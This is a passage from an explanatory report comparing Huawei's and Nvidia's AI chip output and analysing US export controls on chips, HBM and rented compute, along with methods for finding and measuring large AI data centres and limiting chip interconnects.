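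Smuggling would narrow the gap but not close it. If Huawei obtained ten times as much foreign HBM as Chinese HBM in 2028, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI estimates that the foreign HBM would cost more than $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte. The Shenzhen dealer's price works out to $110 to $170 a gigabyte, depending on whether a stack holds 36 or 24 gigabytes. At that price, the same amount would cost $300 billion or more.

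Epoch AI's most favourable case for 2030 assumes 18 times as many Chinese HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

After that, much depends on Huawei's plan to stack logic dies on top of one another, as it already does in phones. The first stacked Ascend is due in 2030. Huawei aims to fit 400 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint in its phone chips by 2031, up from 238 million in 2026. But large dies are much harder to stack than phone dies. At the defect rate used above, about half of all pairs of phone dies would work, compared with 1 or 2% of pairs of 800-square-millimetre dies. Large dies also produce far more heat. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser dies in 2028, so Huawei may still be behind even if it reaches its target.

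### What 2026 has already tested

Events have overtaken several of these assumptions:

| Forecast | Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire | Huawei makes 1 to 2 million chips in 2026 | About 1.5 million expected, half of them with slower memory |
| McGuire | Nvidia makes 6.75 million chips in 2026 | About 5.9 million expected |
| ChinaTalk | Huawei has nothing better than an H100 until late 2027 | Huawei has moved the 960DT forward to early 2027 |
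| ChinaTalk | Nvidia's late-2027 chip is 26 times as powerful as Huawei's | Nvidia has reportedly cancelled the four-die Rubin Ultra and delayed its rack |
| Epoch AI | Chinese HBM supplies 240,000 chips in 2026 | CXMT was only about to start limited HBM3E production in late October |
| Epoch AI | Huawei ships 8,192-chip supernodes in late 2026 | The machine on sale has 1,024 chips |

The forecasters were too pessimistic about Huawei's schedule and too optimistic about its memory supply and the size of its machines. The new schedule mostly affects the gap per chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, based on 35 PFLOPS in FP4 for Rubin and 2 for the Ascend 950. If the 960 arrives early with 4 PFLOPS, the ratio falls to about nine. But a chip that depends on smuggled memory may be available only in small numbers.

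None of these errors changes the conclusion about total output. Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 is still 3 to 4% of Nvidia's, close to what McGuire predicted, although he was wrong about both companies' production.

### Why a better system is not a substitute for chips

The formula for a single machine's throughput also gives a company's total computing power. Links, racks and cooling mainly raise utilisation, which can't exceed 100%. Suppose Nvidia's customers achieve 40% utilisation and Huawei's achieve 100%. Nvidia's 26-fold lead would shrink by a factor of 2.5, leaving it with more than ten times as much useful computing power as Huawei. Realistic improvements in utilisation are much smaller, so they would close less of the gap.

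System design can also save chips indirectly, for instance by making slower memory usable for part of the work, as with the 950PR. But Nvidia is also enlarging its scale-up domains, separating prompt processing from text generation and tuning its software, and it applies each improvement to far more chips. Huawei catches up only where it improves faster than Nvidia. As McGuire said in the interview, putting 15,000 chips in a system gives a company little advantage if it can build only four such systems.

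More chips can make up for weaker ones more easily in a single project than across a whole market. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 amount to about three times the compute of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which McGuire called the largest AI data centre in operation in December 2025. If the Chinese government gave most of the chips to one developer, it could assemble a very large training cluster. McGuire accepts that Huawei might be able to supply one strong Chinese AI company this way. Other Chinese developers, and everyone who wants to use their models, would have to share the rest.

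### What Chinese models reveal about Chinese chips

The best Chinese models trail the best public American ones by months, while Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years. The shorter lag in models does not by itself show that the hardware gap hardly matters, or that it is smaller than the forecasts suggest.

A simple calculation shows why neither follows. Better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. If they cut it by a factor of three each year, a developer with a constant 1/26 of the leader's computing power would reach the same level about three years later:

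ln 26 ÷ ln 3 = 3.0 years

A developer with a quarter of the leader's computing power would be about 15 months behind, and one with about 58% would be six months behind. Huawei's chips don't give Chinese developers 58% of American computing power, so something else must explain most of their success.

Foreign chips are one explanation. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800s and reportedly returned to Nvidia after failing to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia's hardware when they can get it. McGuire points out that US rules also let them rent American chips through cloud services. Models trained on American chips don't show how well Huawei's chips perform.

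Ideas also spread faster than hardware. Chinese developers can read published research and train on the output of stronger models, so they don't have to repeat all the leader's experiments. And a developer needs enough chips for its own training run, whatever its country's total.

Success on Ascend itself is better evidence, but it has to involve the hard part of training. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, describes a project that used about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to adjust all the model's weights, so the chips and software can handle a job of that kind. But post-training starts from a finished model and usually needs far less computing power than the original training. A leading model trained on Ascend from the start, with the number of chips and the training time made public, would be much stronger evidence.

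A hardware shortage may also have little effect on benchmark scores while limiting how many experiments a company can run and how many users it can serve. DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its main constraint, even as its models came close to the American ones.

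## Export rules when throughput comes from the whole system

Chinese developers depend on Huawei's chips largely because US export rules keep the strongest American ones out of China. Most of these rules are based on the performance of a single chip. A supernode's output also depends on how many chips it has and how fast its links are, so rules that block the strongest chips can still allow a powerful supernode built from weaker ones.

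The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the US export rules. A company needs a BIS licence to send a listed item to China, and BIS normally refuses licences for the strongest chips. The rules also cover many products that foreign factories make with American technology, including chips from TSMC.

BIS scores chips by total processing performance (TPP) and performance density:

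TPP = trillions of operations a second × bits per operation

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

Multiplying by the number of bits removes most of the advantage of shorter formats. Each GPU in a GB200 NVL72 scores 40,000 in both BF16 (2,500 × 16) and FP8 (5,000 × 8). The rule uses the highest score across formats and excludes the extra speed from sparsity.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed, both directions (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
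|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,832 | 19 | 400 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 19 | 900 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia GPU in a GB200 rack | 40,000 | 25 | 1,800 | 8,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,500 | 9 | about 800 | 3,200 |

### Link speed in the 2022 rule

The first broad rule on AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect in October 2022. It required a licence only for chips that had both a score of at least 4,800, calculated in nearly the same way as TPP, and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The law firm Covington's summary, *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), gives the exact measure of link speed as the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs",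 excluding connections to memory.

Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. The restriction applied only to chips that did, so Nvidia could keep selling to China by lowering either figure, and it lowered the link speed. The H800's NVLink speed was reduced to 400 gigabytes a second, and its ordinary server connection added 128, for a total of 528.

Link speed is a sensible thing to measure because fast links distinguish a supernode from a room full of servers, but the limit was too high to stop large training runs. A chip just under it could send almost 300 gigabytes a second in each direction. By DeepSeek's estimate for V4-Pro, that is enough for a chip performing about 1,800 trillion operations a second, close to the H100's FP8 peak, to overlap all expert traffic with computation. DeepSeek also adapted V3's training to the H800's slower links. The limit hampered tensor parallelism and fast text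 generation more.

### Performance density in the 2023 rule

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced total processing performance (TPP) and dropped the link-speed limit. In one reply to public comments in the same document, the agency says it kept link speed, but the revised entry for chips contains no such limit. Under the new rule, the H800 needed a licence because of its TPP alone.

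BIS added performance density partly to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into a machine as powerful as one made of restricted chips. These are the limits for data-centre chips:

| TPP | Performance density that triggers the licence requirement |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| Below 1,600 | None |

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 get the strictest treatment only if their density is 5.92 or more. For chips between the limits, exporters can sometimes use an exception after notifying the government. Chips for other uses, such as gaming, are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

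The density test forces a seller to spread performance over more silicon. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 needs a die area of more than 1,500 square millimetres to stay below 1.6, and a lithography machine can print only 858 at a time. The best unrestricted chip on a single die therefore has a TPP just under 2,400. Nvidia built the H20 for China almost exactly to that limit, with a TPP of 2,368 on a die of 814 square millimetres.

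But the H20 also showed that the two measures miss memory and link speed. It has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it reads its memory about 20% faster and its links run at full speed. That makes it a strong chip for generating text, particularly when many are linked together. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to obtain export licences for the H20 and for any chip with the same memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. A letter to one company had made link speed a criterion again, though the government agreed that summer to license the H20.

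### Matching a GB200 rack with small chips

A chip that performs 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 1,600 and needs a die area of more than 500 square millimetres to avoid the licence requirement. The density test doesn't apply to a chip with a TPP of 1,599, so it could be a small chip made with TSMC's best process.

The peak of a GB200 NVL72 is 180 PFLOPS, or 180,000 trillion operations a second, so matching it takes

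180,000 ÷ 100 = 1,800 chips

The total TPP is also the same, at 2.88 million. The machine would fill about 28 cabinets at Huawei's 64 chips per cabinet, so many of its links would have to be optical.

Suppose Nvidia's rack runs a model with tensor parallelism across groups of eight GPUs. Matching the peak performance of one group takes 200 small chips. In a ring exchange, each chip sends nearly twice the amount of data being combined, however large the group, so total traffic among the 200 chips is about 28 times that among the eight GPUs.

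In the table, a step on Nvidia's rack takes 80 milliseconds of computing and 20 of exposed communication. The small chips use as much power per operation as Nvidia's, and each has linear-drive optical links to one tier of switches, at 10 picojoules per bit for each end:

| | GB200 NVL72 | 1,800 chips, slower links | 1,800 chips, fast links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link speed per chip, each direction | 900 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
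| Step time | 100 ms | 182 ms | 103 ms |
| Utilisation, if Nvidia's rack reaches 40% | 40% | 22% | 39% |
| Power | 145 kW | 203 kW | 404 kW |
| Energy per step | 14.5 kJ | 36.9 kJ | 41.5 kJ |

With the weaker chips, the operator either gets lower utilisation or draws more power, and uses 2.5 to 2.9 times as much energy for the same work. Chips only as efficient as Huawei's 910C would need at least four times as much. These estimates leave out the extra switch chips and the fixed delays, which matter because a ring of 200 chips takes 398 rounds instead of 14. The group would also fail more often, since at the interruption rate of Llama 3.1's training, 1,800 chips have an interruption about every 28 hours, compared with every 29 days for 72.

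An operator would probably avoid such large tensor groups and use more pipeline stages, which would leave chips idle some of the time. Mixture-of-experts models would suit the machine better. By DeepSeek's ratio, a chip this slow needs only about 16 gigabytes a second to overlap its expert traffic with computation in training, about a third of what one 400-gigabit network card provides.

Many small chips can therefore replace a restricted machine for some work, though they require much more energy and equipment. The rule for complete computers wouldn't prevent this. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2023 that the rule restricts computers that contain a restricted chip and judges performance one chip at a time. A machine with 1,800 unrestricted chips falls outside that rule, whatever their combined speed.

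### Memory as a limit

The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted HBM itself in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). The rule limits memory bandwidth per unit of stack area to 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM2E, a generation from around 2020, delivers about 460 gigabytes a second from 110 square millimetres, or 4.2 per square millimetre. The limit therefore covers every kind of HBM that an AI chipmaker would want.

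This rule affects supernodes more directly than a limit on finished chips does, because every accelerator Huawei adds needs its own memory. But it covers only separate HBM stacks. HBM already packaged with a processor falls under the chip rules, so it can be exported without a licence if the processor is too weak to need one. That may explain why smugglers reportedly attach HBM to worthless processors and remove it in China.

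In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules for finished chips. It replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips with a "TPP less than 21,000" and a total memory bandwidth "less than 6,500 GB/s". AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s, is just under both limits. The H200 is well under them, while the GPUs in a GB200 rack exceed both.

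An exporter has to meet several conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and exports to China don't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau stay at or below 50% of shipments to American customers.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips before they leave the United States.
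- The buyer screens its customers and prevents unauthorised remote use.

Pillsbury, a law firm, adds that the government takes a 25% fee on these sales.

The 50% condition could allow large exports. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could apply to send 500,000 to China. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100. By that measure, the 500,000 chips would have more than half the computing power of all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

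The two performance limits still apply to each chip. About 182 H200s match a GB200 rack in BF16 arithmetic, and 120 match it in memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth adds up well across chips because each chip reads its own memory. Applicants must report link bandwidth, but the rule doesn't limit it. Nvidia's standard H200 servers link only eight chips, so the buyer gets many small scale-up domains unless another company supplies a way to join them.

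### The supercomputer definition

One of the 2022 rules does set a threshold for a whole machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 PFLOPS of 64-bit arithmetic or 200 PFLOPS of 32-bit arithmetic "within a 41,600 ft3 or smaller envelope". That is 1,178 cubic metres, enough for 400 racks if each takes up 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet.

A company needs a licence to supply certain listed items, including chips too weak to need one for other uses, if it knows that they are for such a machine in China. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor* gives the threshold for these weaker chips as 8 trillion operations a second or a link speed of 150 gigabytes a second. The 1,800 small chips would easily meet this threshold, but their machine would not qualify, because its total would be 90 PFLOPS even if each chip ran 32-bit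 arithmetic at half its 16-bit speed.

The definition fits scientific computers better than AI machines, which use much shorter numbers. A GB200 NVL72 rack has about 2.9 PFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic and 5.8 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so reaching either threshold takes 35 racks. Those racks would fill about 5% of the permitted volume, or somewhat more if aisles are counted. The newer GB300 rack has only about 0.1 PFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic, because Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit circuits to make room for circuits that handle shorter formats.

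It is also unclear what counts as 32-bit. Nvidia's chips have a mode called TF32, which stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them at lower precision. A GB200 rack reaches 90 PFLOPS in this mode. If TF32 counts, it takes three racks instead of 35 to make a supercomputer.

In 2025, Xu said the full Atlas 950, with 8,192 chips, consists of 160 cabinets and takes up 1,000 square metres of floor. At a height of 2.3 metres, it occupies about twice the volume in the definition. Half of it would fit, but the definition leaves open whether part of a larger system counts.

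An operator could also exploit the volume limit by spacing racks farther apart. With 34 GB200 racks in every 1,178 cubic metres, 32-bit performance stays just below the threshold. Under a 3-metre ceiling, each rack would need about 11.5 square metres of floor, which costs little compared with a $3 million rack. The copper links stay inside each rack, and optical links can cover the longer distances between racks. The volume limit made more sense when a powerful machine had to be compact. BIS might treat such a layout as evasion, but it would have to argue that the empty space doesn't matter.

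The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that BIS was failing to enforce the rule. It said Tencent had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, which very likely breached the supercomputer limits, and that the cluster DeepSeek used for V3 probably breached them too.

The second claim depends on measuring performance in TF32. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported have about 137 PFLOPS in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is below the threshold, but about 1,000 in TF32. The cluster may also have contained more chips than the training run used. But the think tank is right about the rule's practical weakness. The rule depends on what the exporter knows, and a seller that delivers servers to a distributor may never learn how many end up in one building. Finding out would require on-site checks.

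### Limits on quantity and the rules in force

BIS has another measure, adjusted peak performance, which adds up the performance of the chips in a computer. It counts only 64-bit arithmetic, so it has the same problem as the supercomputer definition. A simple sum of TPP is a better measure for AI chips, and the government has tried this twice.

The first attempt was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration published in its last days. It would have given most countries an allowance of 790 million TPP each through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Small buyers could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without it counting against their country's allowance. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

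The second is in force. On 19 November 2026 the government formally withdrew most of the Biden rule and replaced it with a narrower one, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The new rule applies to data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Until then, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not import, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export.

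The limit is 12 million TPP, which equals about 300 of the GPUs in GB200 racks (just over four racks) or about 758 H100s or H800s. DeepSeek used roughly 2.8 million H800-hours to train V3, so a company renting just under the limit could repeat that run in about five months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count as one if their operators link them to share resources and balance work.

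Data centres that already supplied more than this have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, and it doesn't cover separate HBM. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk of diversion to China, with an exception for American companies. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with the rules for physical shipments.

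Adding up the chips' TPP closes the loophole for small chips, as long as those chips need a licence. But the total ignores differences between the links, so two data centres with the same total TPP can differ several-fold in useful output, as SemiAnalysis found when it compared racks to eight-chip servers. A rule based on measured throughput would be fairer in principle, but software can change throughput within weeks, whereas a laboratory needs to check a chip's TPP only once.

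In December 2026, the TPP and density limits, the HBM limit, the supercomputer rule, the January licensing policy and the November rule apply together. The 50% condition limits total sales of each product, and the 12-million limit applies to rented computing power, but none of the rules directly caps the number of chips a Chinese company may own.

The rules could soon change again. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027. In *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, Morales (2026) reports that Nvidia has told customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, and mentions a bill pending in the Senate. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would write controls on rented computing power into law. Bills lapse if both chambers have not passed them by the end of this Congress on 3 January 2027.

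### Controlling the other parts of a supernode

Since a supernode needs more than accelerators, the government could also restrict its other parts. The options differ in how much China depends on imports and how much ordinary trade a restriction would disrupt:

| Part | Main makers | Civilian trade at risk | China's own supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch chips | Broadcom, Nvidia and Marvell (US); Huawei | Ordinary data centres and telecommunications | Huawei has its own; other companies import more |
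| Optical modules | Innolight and Eoptolink (China); Coherent (US) | Data centres worldwide | Plenty of modules, but some imported lasers and signal processors |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | Little, since most HBM goes into AI chips | Only beginning |
| Manufacturing tools | ASML (Netherlands); Tokyo Electron (Japan); Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US) | Chips for cars, phones and appliances | Growing in etching and deposition, weak in lithography |

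Switches are a poor target for export controls. BIS said in 2023 that it had not intended its chip rules to cover telecommunications equipment, and a limit on switch speed can't easily separate AI systems from ordinary networking. An NVSwitch chip in a GB200 rack carries 28.8 terabits a second in each direction, while Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, an Ethernet chip used in ordinary data centres, carries 51.2, so any limit low enough to cover the NVSwitch chip would also cover Tomahawk 5. A restriction also wouldn't affect Huawei's supernodes, which use the company's own switch chips. It would mainly hurt Huawei's Chinese rivals and could lead them to buy networking equipment from Huawei.

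A ban on exporting optical modules would achieve even less, because China makes so many of them. American data centres buy modules from Chinese companies, so China could retaliate by withholding them. The more useful targets are the signal processors and the fastest lasers inside the modules. Huawei's linear-drive modules already work without a signal processor, so only the lasers remain as a target there. Restricting them might slow Huawei's newest optics, but it would also cut off Chinese module makers, including the companies that supply American customers.

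HBM is a much better target for export controls. Three foreign companies make nearly all of it, few civilian products need it, and memory was the main limit on Huawei's production in late 2026. The government has already restricted it, so the remaining gains would come from enforcement, for example by treating HBM packaged with a nominal processor as memory. Timing also matters, because the original rule left Chinese companies time to stockpile enough memory for roughly 1.6 million 910Cs.

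Chipmaking tools matter even more in the long run, because they determine how much HBM and how many logic dies China can make for itself. Restricting them works slowly, since machines already in Chinese factories keep running, although they need spare parts and service. It is also costly, because China provided about a third of ASML's sales in 2024, and the DUV machines that print Ascend dies also print simple chips for cars. The United States needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation, or its own companies lose sales to foreign competitors. But China has no good substitute for the best lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built an EUV prototype, which had not yet produced working chips.

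### Tighter rules or faster substitution

The main argument against tighter rules is that they create a protected market for Huawei. Without them, Chinese companies would buy more from Nvidia, and Huawei would have fewer customers to pay for its research and test its software. DeepSeek's work to prepare V4 for Ascend chips is some evidence for this. Foreign manufacturers may also avoid American parts so that US rules don't apply to their products. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in 2023 that its rules may let Chinese suppliers fill gaps in the market.

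Supporters of tighter rules answer that a memory shortage limits Huawei's production, so extra orders can't produce extra chips. For the same reason, allowing H200 sales would probably do little to reduce Huawei's output, but it would add to the total computing power in China. China had also committed before 2022 to replacing foreign chips.

Supporters of export controls have the better argument on hardware for the next few years. Their case is weaker on software, because developers who can't get Nvidia's chips have to make Huawei's Ascend chips work, and what they learn will still be useful when Huawei can produce more of them.

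The 2023 rule contains a reasonable test for choosing what to restrict. BIS wrote that its controls should apply to "key gateway items" that Chinese companies need but that China doesn't make. HBM and lithography machines pass that test in late 2026, while optical modules and Huawei's switches fail it. HBM could fail it too by the end of the decade. If CXMT expands as fast as SemiAnalysis expects, and most of its stacks work, a ban on foreign memory will limit Huawei much less than it does now.

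## Finding and measuring large clusters

A limit on total computing power, such as the 12 million TPP in the November rule, works only if someone can find the chips and count them. Supernodes make the chips easier to find, because a building full of them needs a large grid connection, a lot of cooling equipment and parts that few companies make. But two sites that look alike and use the same amount of electricity can differ several-fold in computing power, depending on what is in the racks.

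### What an outsider can see

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres. Its *Methodology* explains that analysts learn of a site from news, permits or company statements, then look for it in satellite images. Cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the cooling is hard to hide because billions of dollars' worth of equipment would overheat without it.

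*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' records, alongside infrared images and inspections, to find undeclared sites. A 100-megawatt site full of Vera Rubin racks, for instance, needs about 50 coolant distribution units of the 1.8-megawatt size Supermicro ships, and few other customers would order that many.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States. Sites below 100 megawatts often go unnoticed, and Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious fans outside. An operator trying to hide a cluster could also split the chips among many small sites or release the heat into a river.

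*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, and better methods of distributed training could let many small sites work as one. Tracking is weaker for chips that a country makes itself, unless inspectors can enter its factories.

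### From fans to IT power

Once analysts have found a site, they estimate its IT power, which is the electricity that the computing equipment uses. Epoch AI's formula is

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI derives the capacity of each unit from its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products.

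One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model puts their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion. Each tower can therefore remove about 30 megawatts of heat, and a site with 100 megawatts of IT power would need about four towers.

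Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice the figure from Epoch AI's model. In checks against other evidence, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value, though Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of the same data. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

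Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI's analysts at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated the power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Comparing estimates from several independent sources helps catch such mistakes. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates of total power ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the analysts settled on 147.

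### From IT power to operations per second

Suppose the images point to 100 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI assumes that a site's total IT power is 1.14 times that of its AI servers, because storage and other equipment need power too. That leaves 100 ÷ 1.14 = 87.7 megawatts for the AI systems. If they are GB200 NVL72 racks at 145 kilowatts each, the site holds

87,700 ÷ 145 = 605 racks, or about 43,600 GPUs

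Each GPU has a dense FP8 peak of 5 PFLOPS, so the total is about 218,000 PFLOPS. Epoch AI divides such totals by the H100's 8-bit peak of 1.979 PFLOPS, which gives 110,000 H100-equivalents here. The table repeats the calculation for two other systems:

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix384 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per system | 145 kW | 559 kW | 220 kW |
| Systems on the site | 605 | 157 | 399 |
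| Racks | 605 | about 2,500 | 399 |
| Accelerators | 43,600 | 60,300 | 28,700 |
| 8-bit peak, thousand PFLOPS | 218 | 91 | 502 |
| H100-equivalents | 110,000 | 46,000 | 254,000 |

CloudMatrix384 has the most chips but the least computing power. An analyst who mistook a CloudMatrix384 site for a GB200 site would overestimate its computing power by a factor of 2.4, which is larger than the typical error of a factor of 1.4 in estimates of electrical power. If the electrical power estimate is off by up to 1.4 times in either direction, the GB200 site has 79,000 to 154,000 H100-equivalents and the CloudMatrix384 site has 33,000 to 64,000, so the ranges don't overlap.

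The ratio of computing power to electrical power also changes when a site changes its chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the campus at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts in September 2026 and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts for 2028. Computing power would grow 4.5-fold while electrical power grew by two-thirds.

Inefficient chips make a cluster easier to see, since matching the GB200 site's peak with CloudMatrix384 takes about 240 megawatts and 6,000 racks. But most of Huawei's machines are in China, where analysts have less evidence. Chinese substations, for example, are often inside buildings. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site uses, it infers them from estimates of what the owner has bought. This works well for Google, but less well for a company that may have a mixture of Ascend chips, stockpiled H800s and smuggled GPUs.

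### Counting racks and checking connections

Inspectors who can enter the building can quickly measure a cluster by counting its chips. Scher and Thiergart propose such counts, along with cameras to make sure no chips leave, and neither needs new technology. Supernodes make the count easier, since 605 racks are much simpler to check than 43,600 GPUs. A Vera Rubin rack also weighs about 1.8 tonnes, so moving one unnoticed is hard.

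A rack count doesn't show what is inside each rack, though. The features that speed up repairs also let an operator pull out a tray of four GPUs without disturbing the rest. If someone had altered six of the 605 racks, inspectors who opened 60 at random would have about a 47% chance of finding at least one. Seals on the trays would help, but technicians would have to break them for every repair.

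Operators could also declare how their chips connect, so that inspectors know which racks can work together on one job. Management software already shows operators much of this information. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) questions whether regulators could rely on this software if an operator were dishonest, because it may be cheap to tamper with. Data from switches and network cards would be harder to fake, but each device detects only the devices connected directly to it, and clusters mix equipment from several suppliers. For now, inspectors would have to check the cables to confirm a declared layout.

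### Limiting the links

A more ambitious proposal, known as the "fixed set", would stop chips from forming a large cluster at all. A manufacturer would assemble chips into a pod, where they could exchange data with each other at full speed but with anything outside only very slowly. O'Gara and colleagues trace the idea to a 2024 paper by Kulp and others at RAND, an American research institute. Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* shows that the RAND paper was written with export controls in mind. Chips with built-in limits might not need an export licence, since a buyer could run models on them but couldn't combine them for a large training run.

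O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable version, in which each chip checks the cryptographic identity of the chips it connects to and accepts only a certain number, which a regulator could raise or lower. Encrypting the links could enforce this limit, because a chip without the right key couldn't read the data. The H100 already has circuits to encrypt its connection to the server, but NVLink would need them too.

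Slow external links can block training without blocking text generation because the two need very different amounts of traffic. Scher and Thiergart calculate this for Llama 3.1 405B on pods of 128 H100s:

- In training, each pod sends about 812 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second.
- In use, a pod reads at most about 40,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes a second.

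The first figure is 1.5 million times the second. Distributed training narrows the gap by letting pods train separately for many steps and then exchange compressed results. Scher and Thiergart assume that this cuts traffic by a factor of 10,000, to 13.1 megabytes a second, though that factor is a rough guess that combines results from small models and from fine-tuning. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, which would still slow such training about a hundredfold.

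At 125 kilobytes a second, loading the model would take 75 days, so the pods would need short periods of fast access, perhaps every 48 hours. Pods could exchange weights during these periods, but they would run about 28,000 training steps between exchanges, and the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite used at most 500.

The limit would also rule out some ordinary uses. For example, moving the 0.9-gigabyte cache for an average Huawei Cloud prompt would take two hours instead of 18 milliseconds. Pods that produce images or video might exceed the limit too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had already warned that limits on links could affect other workloads, although it described them as more targeted than denying access to chips.

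Supernodes create another problem, because a single pod can be powerful enough for serious training. At 40% of peak FP8 performance, 128 H100s would take about three years to perform 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in recent US state AI laws. One Ascend 960 supernode with 4,096 chips, due in 2027, would take 36 days. A workable rule would have to limit a pod's total computing power as well as its external links.

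Security is the most serious objection. An attacker who compromised only a few devices could use them as a bridge to carry gradients between pods. The pods also need a secure way to accept replacement parts. At the failure rate of Llama 3.1's training, a 128-chip pod would be interrupted about every 16 days, often because of broken hardware, and a procedure that lets technicians replace chips could also let them add unauthorised ones.

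*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the enforced bandwidth limit doesn't exist yet and that nobody has worked out thresholds that would stop frontier training but allow other large computing jobs. Scher and Thiergart's calculation is a start, but they call it illustrative. They think operators could downgrade existing network equipment within two years, with inspectors and cameras checking that they had. Limits built into the chips would take longer, because companies would have to design new chips and wait for them to replace the old ones.

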